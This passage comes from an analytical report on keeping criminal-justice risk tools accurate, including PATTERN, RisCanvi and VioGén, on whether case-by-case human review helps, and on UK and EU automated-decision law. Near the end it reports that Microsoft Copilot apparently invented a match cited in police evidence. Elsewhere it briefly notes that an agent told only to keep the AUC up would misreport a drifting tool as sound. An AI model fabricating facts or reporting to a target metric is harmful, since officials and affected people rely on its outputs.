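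For that study, researchers wrote a program to apply the rules. Specialists in sentence enforcement checked samples of its labels and explained the mistakes, and the researchers corrected the program until its labels matched the specialists' judgments. It then reproduced the correct labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. This produced 17,542 labelled releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi is currently trained on. This counts against a strong version of premise 3, since software took over a task that had delayed retraining for years. The specialists had to work out the rules only once, although a change in sentencing law could require them to do it again. However, the program could not shorten the five years, and the most recent releases in the study were in 2019.

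### PATTERN's hidden errors

No criminal justice tool has a better documented maintenance history than PATTERN, the risk assessment system for US federal prisons. The First Step Act of December 2018 required the attorney general to create the system and to review, validate and publish it "on an annual basis". Staff began using it in January 2020. It has two scales for men and two for women, with one in each pair for any reoffending and the other for violent reoffending. Each scale adds up points to rate the prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk, and the higher of the two ratings counts.

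The boundary between low and medium risk matters most. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days. Those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments earn five more, or about 60 more a year. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before their credits count.

In August 2020, the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to do the yearly review. They soon found mistakes, which the agency published in its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). Three items had the wrong point values. On the women's violence scale, for example, criminal history was worth up to 20 points instead of up to 10. One boundary between risk levels was also wrong.

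The data used to set the weights also contained errors. The developers had used people's age at release, but staff have to score prisoners on their age at assessment. They had also counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day of work in a prison factory as a separate work programme. When the consultants corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

They then scored everyone in custody on 28 November 2020 with both versions. The risk level changed for 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women. Across the boundary between low and medium, 2,337 men moved up and 2,793 moved down. Monitoring only the number of men on each side would have shown a net change of just 456, although the errors had put 5,130 men on the wrong side.

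The AUC did not reveal the errors either. The version with the faulty data had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79, which are high for such a tool. The developers had calculated these figures with the right points while the prisons were using the wrong ones, so the figures did not describe the tool in use. The consultants found the errors by reading the code and comparing it with the written definitions.

The Bureau corrected the points first. The new weights took longer, because the Justice Department wanted to discuss the method with its review committee and others before asking the attorney general to approve it. The department also put off the yearly validation until the consultants had rebuilt the model. It adopted the corrected tool, version 1.3, in April 2022, and prisons began using it that May, after the faulty weights had been in use for more than two years.

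### Accuracy that stays level while errors grow

The published AUCs have been fairly steady since then. Version 1.3 scored between 0.75 and 0.79 when the consultants first tested it, according to a National Institute of Corrections summary of the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports a range of 0.76 to 0.78 for people released in fiscal 2018. The range was 0.745 to 0.776 in the latest test, which covered 40,293 people who left prison in fiscal 2019.

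The example of the ten defendants showed that a tool can rank people well while its scores are far too high, so a steady AUC does not rule out a serious loss of calibration. Calibration can also worsen for only one part of the population, and PATTERN's reviews show signs of this. The consultants compared people of different races who had the same score. The table gives their results for men on the scale for any reoffending, over a three-year follow-up. "Wrongly rated higher" is the share rated medium or high risk among men who had no new arrest or return to custody. "Wrongly rated lower" is the share rated minimum or low risk among men who did have a new arrest or return to custody.

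| Men | Reoffending compared with white men at the same score | Wrongly rated higher | Wrongly rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | – | 19% | 37% |
| Black | 6.6 points lower | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic | 4.3 points lower | 23% | 39% |
| Asian | 9.3 points lower | 12% | 37% |
| Native American | 12.5 points higher | 41% | 25% |

Monitoring only PATTERN's AUC would have missed racial differences in its errors and how they changed between releases. The tool overstates the risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men, and understates it for Native American men. The results for women are similar, although the result for Asian women is based on only 96 people. Between the 2018 and 2019 releases, the gap widened for Black men, grew from 6.9 to 7.9 points for Black women, and narrowed from about 6 points to 4.3 for Hispanic men.

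Calculating these gaps is routine for a program, but deciding which to close is not. On the violence scale, the error for Black men is in the opposite direction, and they are 4.9 percentage points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score. Correcting both scales would raise Black men's scores on the violence scale and lower them on the other. Because the higher of the two ratings counts, some Black men would gain nothing and others could lose credits.

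When groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect tool cannot give them equal rates of both kinds of wrong rating and also make a high rating equally reliable in every group. The consultants prioritised having the same score mean the same risk, a defensible choice and a common one in their field. A prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble might care more about the 41%.

### Finding the cause

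The right fix depends on why the gaps exist. If arrest rates fell faster for Black people than for white people after the developers collected their data, the problem is drift and newer data should help. The consultants think changing arrest rates may have had some influence. But the overstatement for Black women was already present in the data the developers used to build the tool, so drift cannot be the whole explanation. A program that retrained the model whenever it detected drift would have addressed at most part of the problem.

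Arrests are also an imperfect measure of offending. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, PATTERN overstates Black people's offending by more than the 6.6 points, because it overpredicts even the inflated number of arrests. Its apparent understatement on the violence scale might then shrink or disappear. The consultants say it is often difficult or impossible to tell from the data whether a difference between groups is real or comes from bias in the system.

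Using new convictions instead of arrests as the outcome might help. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out which released prisoners had been convicted again, so that developers could make this change. More than two years later, GAO reported that it was still too soon to say whether this would work. Convictions leave out arrests that did not lead to a conviction, but they come later, so developers would have to wait longer for outcomes. Convictions also depend on how prosecutors and courts treat different groups.

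### Moving the line

In April 2022, while the search for a cause continued, the attorney general raised the boundary between low and medium risk on the two scales for any reoffending. The National Institute of Justice says the change was meant to let more people earn the extra credits, reduce racial disparities and continue protecting the public. The Justice Department estimated that 36% more Black men and 26% more Hispanic men might now qualify as minimum or low risk, according to NPR's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias in deciding who's released from prison* (2022). The estimated increases for women were smaller.

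Moving the boundaries did not correct any score. The department acknowledged that a Black man and a white man with the same points still had different chances of rearrest. The change made errors less harmful by placing more people on the favourable side of the boundary. It also meant that the "low" label included people at higher risk. Of the men in the 2019 group whom the new boundaries put at low risk, 31.4% were arrested again or returned to custody within three years, compared with 9.6% of those at minimum risk. Whether it is fair to call 31.4% "low" depends on the consequences of the label, which here are five more days of credit a month.

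The department did not change the violence scales, keeping them as a check on public safety, and this limited what the change to the general scale could do. In the 2019 group, 14,421 men, or 41%, were medium or high risk on both scales, so no boundary on the general scale could have helped them. Only 2,445 were above the boundary on the general scale alone. Software can count these men, but the attorney general still had to decide how many extra arrests to accept in exchange for earlier release, and his three reasons support different answers.

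### Retraining and the choice between models

Retraining a model on old data does not bring it up to date. When the consultants first rebuilt PATTERN, they used the developers' original training sample of people released between fiscal 2009 and 2013. That was sensible for correcting mistakes, since it kept everything else the same. However, it could not deal with cohort bias, because 20-year-olds in that sample were born around 1990, while those in prison today were born around 2006.

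An agency that has new data must still choose a model, because many may fit the data about equally well. Suppose two models each put 30 of 100 prisoners in the wrong group. Their ratings match for everyone if they misplace the same 30 people, but differ for 60 if their errors don't overlap, even though the models are equally accurate. A prisoner's rating could then depend on which model the agency picked.

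*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* measured how serious this problem is for RisCanvi. The researchers looked for simple scoring models that were about as accurate as the best they could find, had smaller differences in error rates between groups, and never raised a prisoner's score for making progress. The many models they found agreed with each other substantially more than the worst case allows, even when their weights differed a good deal. The problem therefore seems milder than one would expect from the theory, at least in Catalonia and for models of this type.

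The problem is milder but still exists, and the researchers propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk rating that any of the models produces. Suppose two models each rate 40 of 100 prisoners as high risk and agree on 30 of them. The choice of model then decides the rating of the 20 prisoners whom only one model rates as high risk, 10 from each model. Under the lowest-rating rule, only the 30 whom both models rate as high risk keep that rating.

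The rule is simple and gives the prisoner the benefit of the doubt, but some of those 20 will reoffend. Because it takes the lowest rating, it can never identify more reoffenders than any one of the models would alone, and external auditors had already found that RisCanvi misses many of them. A prison service that worried more about victims could take the highest rating instead, and the data would not show that this choice was wrong.

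### Restricting or retiring a tool

Sometimes it is better to use a tool for fewer purposes. PATTERN's violence scale for women is a good candidate for removal. Only 285 of the 5,157 women in the 2019 group were arrested for violence within three years, and the scale had rated 76% of those 285 as minimum or low risk. Of the women it rated medium or high, 82% had no such arrest. The general scale already put most of these women at medium or high risk, so if the Bureau had not used the violence scale, only 47 more women would have qualified for the extra credits and nobody else's position would have changed. That effect seems small enough to justify dropping a scale that performs so poorly, though the First Step Act might not allow it.

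Fully retiring a tool is harder still when the law requires one. A police force that chose to adopt a tool, as Durham did with HART, can stop using it when the upkeep costs more than the tool is worth. The Bureau of Prisons cannot simply stop, because the Act requires it to have a risk assessment system. To retire its tool, it would need either a replacement, with years of testing, or a new law. An agency that is free to stop also has to consider what its staff would do without a score. A drifting tool may still be better than unaided judgement, and the agency can only find out by comparing the two.

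### What a yearly check can achieve

Under the Council on Criminal Justice's framework, agencies should reassess each year any system that affects people's liberty. The law has required this of PATTERN from the start, so its history is a fair test of the idea. The first review uncovered errors that affected thousands of people, and later ones made the racial gaps public. In 2022, the department consulted eight academic and government experts and held sessions with 15 other specialists and campaigners, who suggested using convictions and giving less weight to old criminal history. PATTERN has received far more attention than most risk tools.

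But the yearly review relies on old data even when it is on time. The August 2024 review covers people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019, about five or six years earlier. The reviews have also fallen behind schedule. In January 2026, GAO still listed the August 2024 review as the most recent, although it concluded that the department had validated the tool every year as the law requires. The duty to validate PATTERN remains in force, although the duty to report to Congress on the Act expired in 2025.

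The missing review matters more than the earlier ones. Every published test so far has used people who left prison before PATTERN came into use, with scores that the consultants calculated afterwards. The next group, released from October 2019, includes the first people whom the tool scored before release, and those scores could affect whether they reoffend. Before 2020, prisoners had no PATTERN score to lower by finishing a programme. Now some may enrol mainly to lower their score, and finishing a programme may become a weaker predictor of whether they will reoffend. The programmes may also reach more people who benefit from them. No published figures show which effect is larger.

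Those figures will be hard to interpret when they come. The pandemic began within months of PATTERN's introduction and affected who left prison early and how police made arrests. The consultants warned in 2024 that this would confuse the results. The tool remains in use, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), a policy issued in May, tells staff to keep reassessing prisoners with it.

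### Whether AI could do the upkeep

However, AI systems can now do much of what Hester and Labrecque did. An AI agent can read code, compare it with a written definition and rerun a regression. The errors in PATTERN were well suited to such a check. An agent could have looked for them at little cost before the tool went into use and after every revision. If it had found the wrong points in 2019, no prisoner would have received a score based on them. An agency that cannot afford outside consultants would gain even more. These abilities seriously weaken the capability reading of premise 4, which holds that people must do the work because software cannot do it well enough.

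There is little sign that the people who maintain PATTERN have automated this work. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the Justice Department's list of its AI systems describes PATTERN as "agentic" and in use since July 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its use in prisons since 2020. The Federal Bureau of Prisons calls PATTERN automated, but describes a score based on predefined criteria and a reassessment that staff run in an application. The Bureau has also planned a program that would automatically reassess every prisoner each month. It expected to introduce the program in September 2023, and GAO attributes the delay to staff shortages and the departure of key people. The program would apply the tool more often, but would not check whether the tool is accurate.

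Even if an agent took over the upkeep entirely, it would find some questions that it couldn't settle by measuring predictive accuracy. PATTERN counts misconduct in prison, and the consultants discovered that its developers and users had followed different rules. The first version ignored incidents more than ten years old, while the revised version counted everything from the current sentence. The Bureau's scoring form went back ten years but included incidents in pretrial detention, which the developers had left out. An agent could find these discrepancies and calculate how well each rule predicts rearrest. But whether a prisoner's old misconduct should ever stop counting against him is also a question of fairness.

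A defender of full automation could reply that the agent could make these choices too, if the department told it what to aim for. Given the attorney general's three reasons and a weight for each, an agent could probably find better boundaries than his advisers did. But the weights would then be the policy, and someone would have to set them. If the agent inferred them from past decisions instead, it would continue the old policy, including the parts that a new attorney general or a new Congress wanted to change. The answerability reading of premise 4 therefore mostly withstands the objection. Under that reading, people would have far less work than they do now, perhaps a few decisions a year about outcomes, boundaries and acceptable errors.

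The agent's own work would also need checking. Hester and Labrecque found the mistakes partly because they had not built the tool. If an agency used the same AI model to write and review the scoring code, the model could easily misunderstand the definition in the same way both times. Review by a different model would help, and so would review by a person who had seen how prison staff fill in the forms. The agent's instructions matter too, because an agent told to keep the AUC above 0.74 would have reported every year that PATTERN was working properly.

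Faster analysis would also do little to shorten the wait for outcomes. An agent could find early signs that predict reoffending, but it would need complete outcomes to confirm that the signs still worked. An agency that wanted to know how many of the people released this month would go three years without reoffending would have to wait until October 2029.

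## Whether human review of each case helps

A prison worker scoring one man would have had little chance of noticing the errors that the consultants found in PATTERN. Yet most promises of human oversight rely on people in that worker's position, who see one case and one score and can accept or change the score. Monitoring the whole system is a different job, and someone who does one of these jobs well may be unable to do the other.

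Reviewing cases one at a time is a good way to catch an unusual fact. If a defendant is given a 30% risk of missing court because his file contains another man's missed dates, a judge can find that out by asking him. But she would struggle to notice that every score had become too high. Suppose that only 20% of defendants with this score now miss court. If she releases ten of them, she should expect two to miss court instead of three, but there is about a one-in-three chance that three or more will, which would give her no reason to think the score is too high. To tell the difference reliably, she would need someone to collect hundreds of outcomes and sort them by score.

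Judges also get a skewed impression from the outcomes they do see. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), many of the judges interviewed said that a judge suffers more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Custody also hides unnecessary detention from judges, as it does from a model being retrained, so judges mostly learn from experience about scores that were too low.

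### Rules that assume a capable reviewer

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that provide for human involvement. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that they all assume people can oversee an algorithm, but most of the evidence suggests people cannot. Requiring human review also falsely reassures the public about tools that nobody should have adopted, and it shifts the blame for errors from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false face match, for example, their chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

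Much of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. An officer who relies on the burglar-alarm tool may ignore a real break-in because the tool did not flag it, or search a house it did flag even though the owner is at the door explaining that she set off the alarm herself. In London, officers using live face recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explaining how a tool reached its answer can make people trust wrong answers more. In experiments with simulated cases, people who saw a risk score, including judges, also gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, so a score can change a judge's decision even when she believes she is making up her own mind.

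Green also identifies a logical problem with human review. An agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to pick out its wrong predictions.

Parts of this argument are open to challenge. Staff do sometimes catch errors, and Green himself cites a study of a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers overrode many of the tool's mistakes. He also reports that people can do better if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. He says it is an open empirical question how much such designs could improve human review, but he doubts that they could fully fix it.

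A later review gives a better idea of when a person adds something. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing*, Vaccaro and colleagues surveyed more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combinations lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people, and gained where it was not. Falling short of the better partner is compatible with doing better than officials did unaided, so this is no reason to take tools away from them. It may also matter for drift. A tool that was better than its reviewers when it was new could become worse than them as behaviour changes, and their review would then start to be worth having. But the reviewers would need to know that the tool had got worse. (The surveyed studies compared different tasks, so they do not test this directly.)

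Green would put the main effort into checks before adoption rather than human review of each case. An agency would have to justify a tool in writing, show evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval. This makes people who can see the whole system responsible for judging it. But the agency would have to repeat these checks to catch a tool that had drifted since adoption.

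### What judges do with a score

Many judges do not defer to scores. Kentucky made a pretrial risk assessment compulsory in 2011. The Intercept (2020), reporting figures from Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, says that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, with a larger rise among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had gone. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". She also found that the share of defendants released at all had risen only slightly.

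Albright used bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effect of a tool's recommendations from that of its predictions. Judges kept receiving the same predictions, but the recommendations attached to them changed, and this alone affected the judges' decisions. Whoever writes the recommendations therefore takes over some of the judges' discretion, even without changing the model.

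Virginia provides the best evidence on why judges depart from a tool. In the early 2000s its courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. The tool recommended diversion, an alternative to custody, for anyone who scored below a cut-off. People just below the cut-off are nearly the same as people just above it, so Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect of the recommendation by comparing the two groups. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of all the people the tool recommended for diversion.

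Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Judges had given more custody to people with high scores and less to people with low scores, while the total stayed the same. If the scores had given judges useful information about risk, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

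Judges departed furthest from the tool's recommendations when sentencing young defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of custody for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. Young people in Virginia did have a high risk of reoffending, so by the tool's standard the judges were making mistakes. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. The version published five years later (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) estimates that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

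This is a serious reply to Green, who counts many overrides as detrimental. An override that makes a prediction worse can still be a good decision if the law has more than one aim. But discretion also did harm in Virginia. Racial disparities grew in the courts where scores had most influence, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

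Judges in Pennsylvania almost completely ignored the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which has been in use since July 2020. It rates people from 0 to 18 and is supposed to help judges find candidates for alternative sentences. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the score. If a defendant is rated low or high risk, the sentencing form now displays only the words "Additional Information", to suggest ordering a background report.

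For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in the Pennsylvania system, including 15 judges. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision to order a report. One judge didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than most, so ignoring the tool may be even more common than she found. The commission's own figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

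Distrust of algorithms explains little of this, because judges who supported other risk tools ignored this one too. In many counties, the background report contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. Getting one could take 60 days or more, which some defendants would have spent in jail. The training also coincided with the start of the pandemic.

Pruss objects that many studies assume, without evidence, that officials rely uncritically on predictions. Her interviews are evidence against automation bias as a general account of how judges behave. But they give no reason to expect judges to catch a tool's errors, since a judge who never looks at the output cannot check it.

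### Police officers and VioGén

Spanish police rarely change the risk ratings produced by their VioGén software. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the software calculates a rating from the answers. Women with higher ratings get more protection, including regular patrols past their homes. Officers may change the rating, but *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an external audit by Eticas, found that they keep it in 95% of cases. The New York Times found about the same figure, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

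The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) describes one such case. In 2022, after Lobna Hemid reported her husband to the police in Madrid, VioGén rated her as low risk. The police accepted the rating and sent her home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later.

Officers who checked every case properly would still agree with a good tool most of the time, so the 95% figure alone does not prove that they have stopped judging cases for themselves. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and officers change 50 ratings, which means they accept 95%. If every change is a correction, they halve the number of errors. If they choose the 50 at random, they correct about five wrong ratings and spoil about 45 right ones, so the errors rise from 100 to about 140. To find out whether the changes reduce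 errors, someone has to follow up the women whose ratings officers changed and compare them with similar women whose ratings they kept.

Officers' discretion to change a rating, which oversight rules are meant to preserve, led to a serious mistake in at least one case. VioGén rated a woman as low risk, and officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated", the bottom level, without making any more inquiries (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). In 2020 Spain's National Court found against the Interior Ministry because the Civil Guard had not protected her adequately.

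A run of killings in December 2022 and January 2023 then brought VioGén to public attention. According to Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, half of the victims had already reported their situation, and the system had rated many of the women killed as low or medium risk. Even a tool that ranks women well would produce some of this pattern. Spain had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, and VioGén rated about 85% of the women as unlikely to be attacked again. If two in 10,000 of these women were killed in a year, and ten in 10,000 of the rest, there would be 17 deaths among the 85,000 women with the lower ratings and 15 among the other 15,000, even though the second group faced five times the risk.

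An officer can hardly tell from experience whether 85% is the right share. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the security department of the Interior Ministry, reports 7,115,000 assessments since 2007 and 31,352 police users. That is about 227 per user in more than 17 years, or roughly 13 a year. With so few cases, most officers would never see one end in a killing, let alone see enough killings to recognise which ratings were wrong.

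The ministry can see every case and has changed the system. A new protocol, in force since 30 June 2025, replaces six earlier instructions and introduces a successor, VioGén-2. The new model has no "not appreciated" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. This raised the lowest possible rating for every woman at once, so officers can no longer repeat the mistake in the 2020 ruling. Individual officers could have achieved the same result only by overriding the tool in thousands of cases.

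### The case for less discretion

If reviewers often add little, an agency might do better by giving them less to decide. The best-known evidence is a simulation of bail decisions in New York City, published in 2018 by Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors. As Stevenson and Doleac summarise it, letting an algorithm choose whom to detain could reduce crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

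For part of the comparison, the researchers don't have to guess what detained people would have done. New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and 18 of the 90 miss court, while strict judges release 80 and 15 of them miss court. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the ten with the highest risk scores from the algorithm. If five of those ten missed court, 13 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the strict judges' 80. Because both groups contain 80 people, a judge does not look inaccurate merely for preferring to release more defendants.

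This comparison covers only the additional people whom strict judges detain. To estimate results for the whole city, the researchers also had to assume that detained defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. Selective labels make that assumption uncertain.

The simulation also assumes that judges, like the algorithm, decide only on the risk of missed court dates. Stevenson and Doleac think it may therefore have overestimated judges' errors. If judges release 19-year-olds because they do not want teenagers in jail, an algorithm could reduce missed dates by jailing more teenagers, but this would not correct a mistake in the judges' predictions. A court would get the full 24% reduction only by giving up the aim of keeping teenagers out of jail.

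In a more recent field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the PSA's recommendations in a random selection of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the PSA or a large language model would have made them less accurate. These results do not strictly contradict those from New York, because the PSA is a simple points system and the New York algorithm was a machine-learning model. But they do show that a gain in a simulation for one city is a weak basis for automating another county's courts.

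### Whether human judgement adapts to change

People have one clear advantage over a model when conditions change: they can act on the news right away. A judge who hears that the court has started sending reminders can lower her estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing the next day, while a model's estimate can't reflect the change until there is data on outcomes. The Allegheny study suggests that staff can also notice some faulty scores when they have other information about the family.

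Other evidence suggests that habits outlast reforms. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old practice within about five years, and volunteers in Chicago thought that detention hearings had become less careful within two years. Neither finding measures whether the judges' forecasts were accurate. The drift in Kentucky could have been a sensible response if judges had seen more missed court dates, though Stevenson attributed it to habit.

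No study described here compares how well judges and a tool predict before and after the same change. Most likely, people do better than the tool with sudden changes that they know about, and no better or worse with slow ones such as the fall in youth crime. A court could run a simple test of this by asking judges to write down their own estimate before they see the score. After a few years, it could compare both sets of estimates with the outcomes of released defendants, as Montana and colleagues did for their models. This would also make judges form their own view first, which Green lists among the more promising ways to improve review.

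A judge who correctly senses a change still has to guess its size. If three judges hear about the reminders and subtract 2, 10 and 20 percentage points from the same 30% score, identical defendants may get different decisions. The court would do better to collect what its judges have noticed, investigate it, and correct the score for everyone.

### Decisions that are human only on paper

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean making a system sound safe by mentioning that a person is involved, when nobody has shown that the person affects its decisions. A decision can become largely automated in this way without any agency choosing to automate it.

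In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force had not set out to let software make the decision, but its evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. The chief constable at first told MPs that the error came from a web search. In January 2026, he said it came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The invented match was only part of the evidence, and the chief inspector of constabulary also criticised the force for looking for material to support a decision it already favoured.

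Several people handled that evidence, and any of them could have looked up the fixture in a minute. Extra reviewers help only if they check for themselves. Suppose three people review a false claim, and each has a 50% chance of spotting the error if they check. If they all check independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If the second and third don't check because they assume the first already has, the error gets through half the time.

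The records of some US traffic stops may not show that an algorithm played a part. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol uses number-plate cameras nationwide and an algorithm that flags vehicles with suspicious travel patterns. Agents can alert local police, who may then stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding or failing to signal. The officer makes the decision and has a legal reason for it, but might never have looked at the car without the flag. If the report of the stop mentions only the traffic offence, the driver has no way to challenge the flag, and an auditor cannot count how many flagged drivers had done nothing else wrong. To measure what the officer's judgement added, the agency would have to record every flag, including those that officers ignored, and what each search found.

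## What the law allows

Since February 2026, police in the United Kingdom have been allowed to automate more decisions than police in the European Union. In both places, the main rules on automated decisions come from data protection law, which controls how organisations use information about people. These rules apply only to decisions that are "solely automated" and "significant".

Suppose an English police force uses software to predict the risk of reoffending for every suspect it might deal with out of court. An out-of-court disposal, such as a caution or a rehabilitation programme, lets the suspect avoid prosecution. If the predicted risk is above 60%, the suspect is automatically refused a disposal and the case goes to prosecutors. This happens to 200 of the 1,000 suspects scored each year. Durham's HART tool also sorted suspects by risk for a programme of this kind, but an officer could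 override its rating.

### When a decision is solely automated and significant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions required by a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The United Kingdom kept this rule when it left the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

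The fullest official account of "meaningful" is a draft from the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It covers the general rules, not the separate ones for police, but both use the same phrase. A reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, understand the tool's limits, consider the relevant facts, and act before the decision takes effect. The reviewer has to do this for every decision, so if an officer in the example spot-checks 20 of the 200 refusals, the other 180 remain solely automated. The people who designed the tool or typed in the suspect's details do not count as taking part.

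The draft also distinguishes making a decision from applying a fixed rule. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has already decided which to accept, and its card reader applies that choice. The force could argue that its software also applies a fixed rule, since a senior officer chose the 60% threshold. That argument would probably fail, because the software evaluates each suspect to produce the score, and the regulator treats that evaluation as what makes an output a decision. A fixed fine from a speed camera is harder to classify, because the camera applies a rule that people wrote, but the draft lists fines among its examples of legal effects.

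Refusing a suspect an out-of-court disposal is very likely a significant decision, because it exposes the suspect to a trial and a possible sentence, even if no suspect has a legal right to a caution.

### Why police have their own rules

The GDPR does not apply when authorities investigate or prosecute crime, where telling people what the authorities know about them could ruin an investigation. This work is covered by the Law Enforcement Directive, which the EU adopted in 2016 and each member state had to write into its own law. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. The article also restricts decisions based on special categories of data, such as ethnicity and health.

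Britain implemented the Directive in Part 3 of its Data Protection Act. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a government letter to another peer, Lord Katz (2026) confirmed that the "vast majority" of police processing falls under Part 3 rather than the UK GDPR. A force that automatically rejected job applicants would still have to follow the UK GDPR.

Part 3 protects people only against decisions with adverse effects, whereas the general rules also cover favourable ones. According to the explanatory notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, this is because people are unlikely to see most police decisions about them as positive. If the force's software also granted disposals to everyone at or below 60%, the force might argue that these decisions needed no safeguards. But a caution can appear on a criminal record check, so a suspect who disputes the offence could reasonably call it adverse.

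### What British police may now automate

Part 3 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* used to ban significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law required or authorised them. That ban was in section 49, under the heading *Law enforcement processing*. The new sections 50A to 50D, fully in force since 5 February 2026, allow such decisions by default. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the parallel change to the general rules as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

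The English force therefore no longer needs a statute that authorises its automatic refusals, provided the tool uses no sensitive data. It must instead do four things for each suspect:

- give him information about the decision
- let him make representations about it
- let him obtain human intervention
- let him contest it

Some of the older safeguards were more specific. The *Data Protection Act 2018*, as first passed, required police to notify the person in writing that software alone had made the decision. The person then had a month to ask for a review or a new decision, and the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* tells forces to reply within a month. The new sections set neither deadline. According to the explanatory notes, a general notice can satisfy the matching duty in the general rules if it is clear and easy to find. If the same applies to police, a force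 might rely on a page on its website, which a suspect who has just learned that he will be prosecuted may never see. Ministers can add requirements by regulation.

The change may so far have had little practical effect. According to the regulator's older guidance, police rarely make solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes. But that guidance describes the repealed ban, and forces may now find more uses for such decisions.

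English public law adds a limit to those in data protection law. Under a long-standing principle, an authority with discretion may adopt a policy but must stay willing to consider exceptions. A force that refused every suspect above 60%, whatever he said, would probably break that principle even if it gave him all four safeguards. The automatic refusal is therefore legally safer as a first answer that an officer can readily change than as the final one.

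### When review can come after the decision

Police can leave out all four safeguards only when this is necessary to avoid obstructing an inquiry, to avoid prejudicing the prevention or prosecution of crime, or to protect public security, national security or the rights of others. The force must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement.

Section 50C lets the police make an automated decision without telling the person affected, but an officer must review the decision soon afterwards. Not telling them makes most sense where secrecy matters. Suppose software links a car to a burglary gang and adds it to a list of vehicles that officers should stop. If the police told the owner, he could change cars. But the owner takes no part in the review, so if he only bought the car last week, he cannot explain that.

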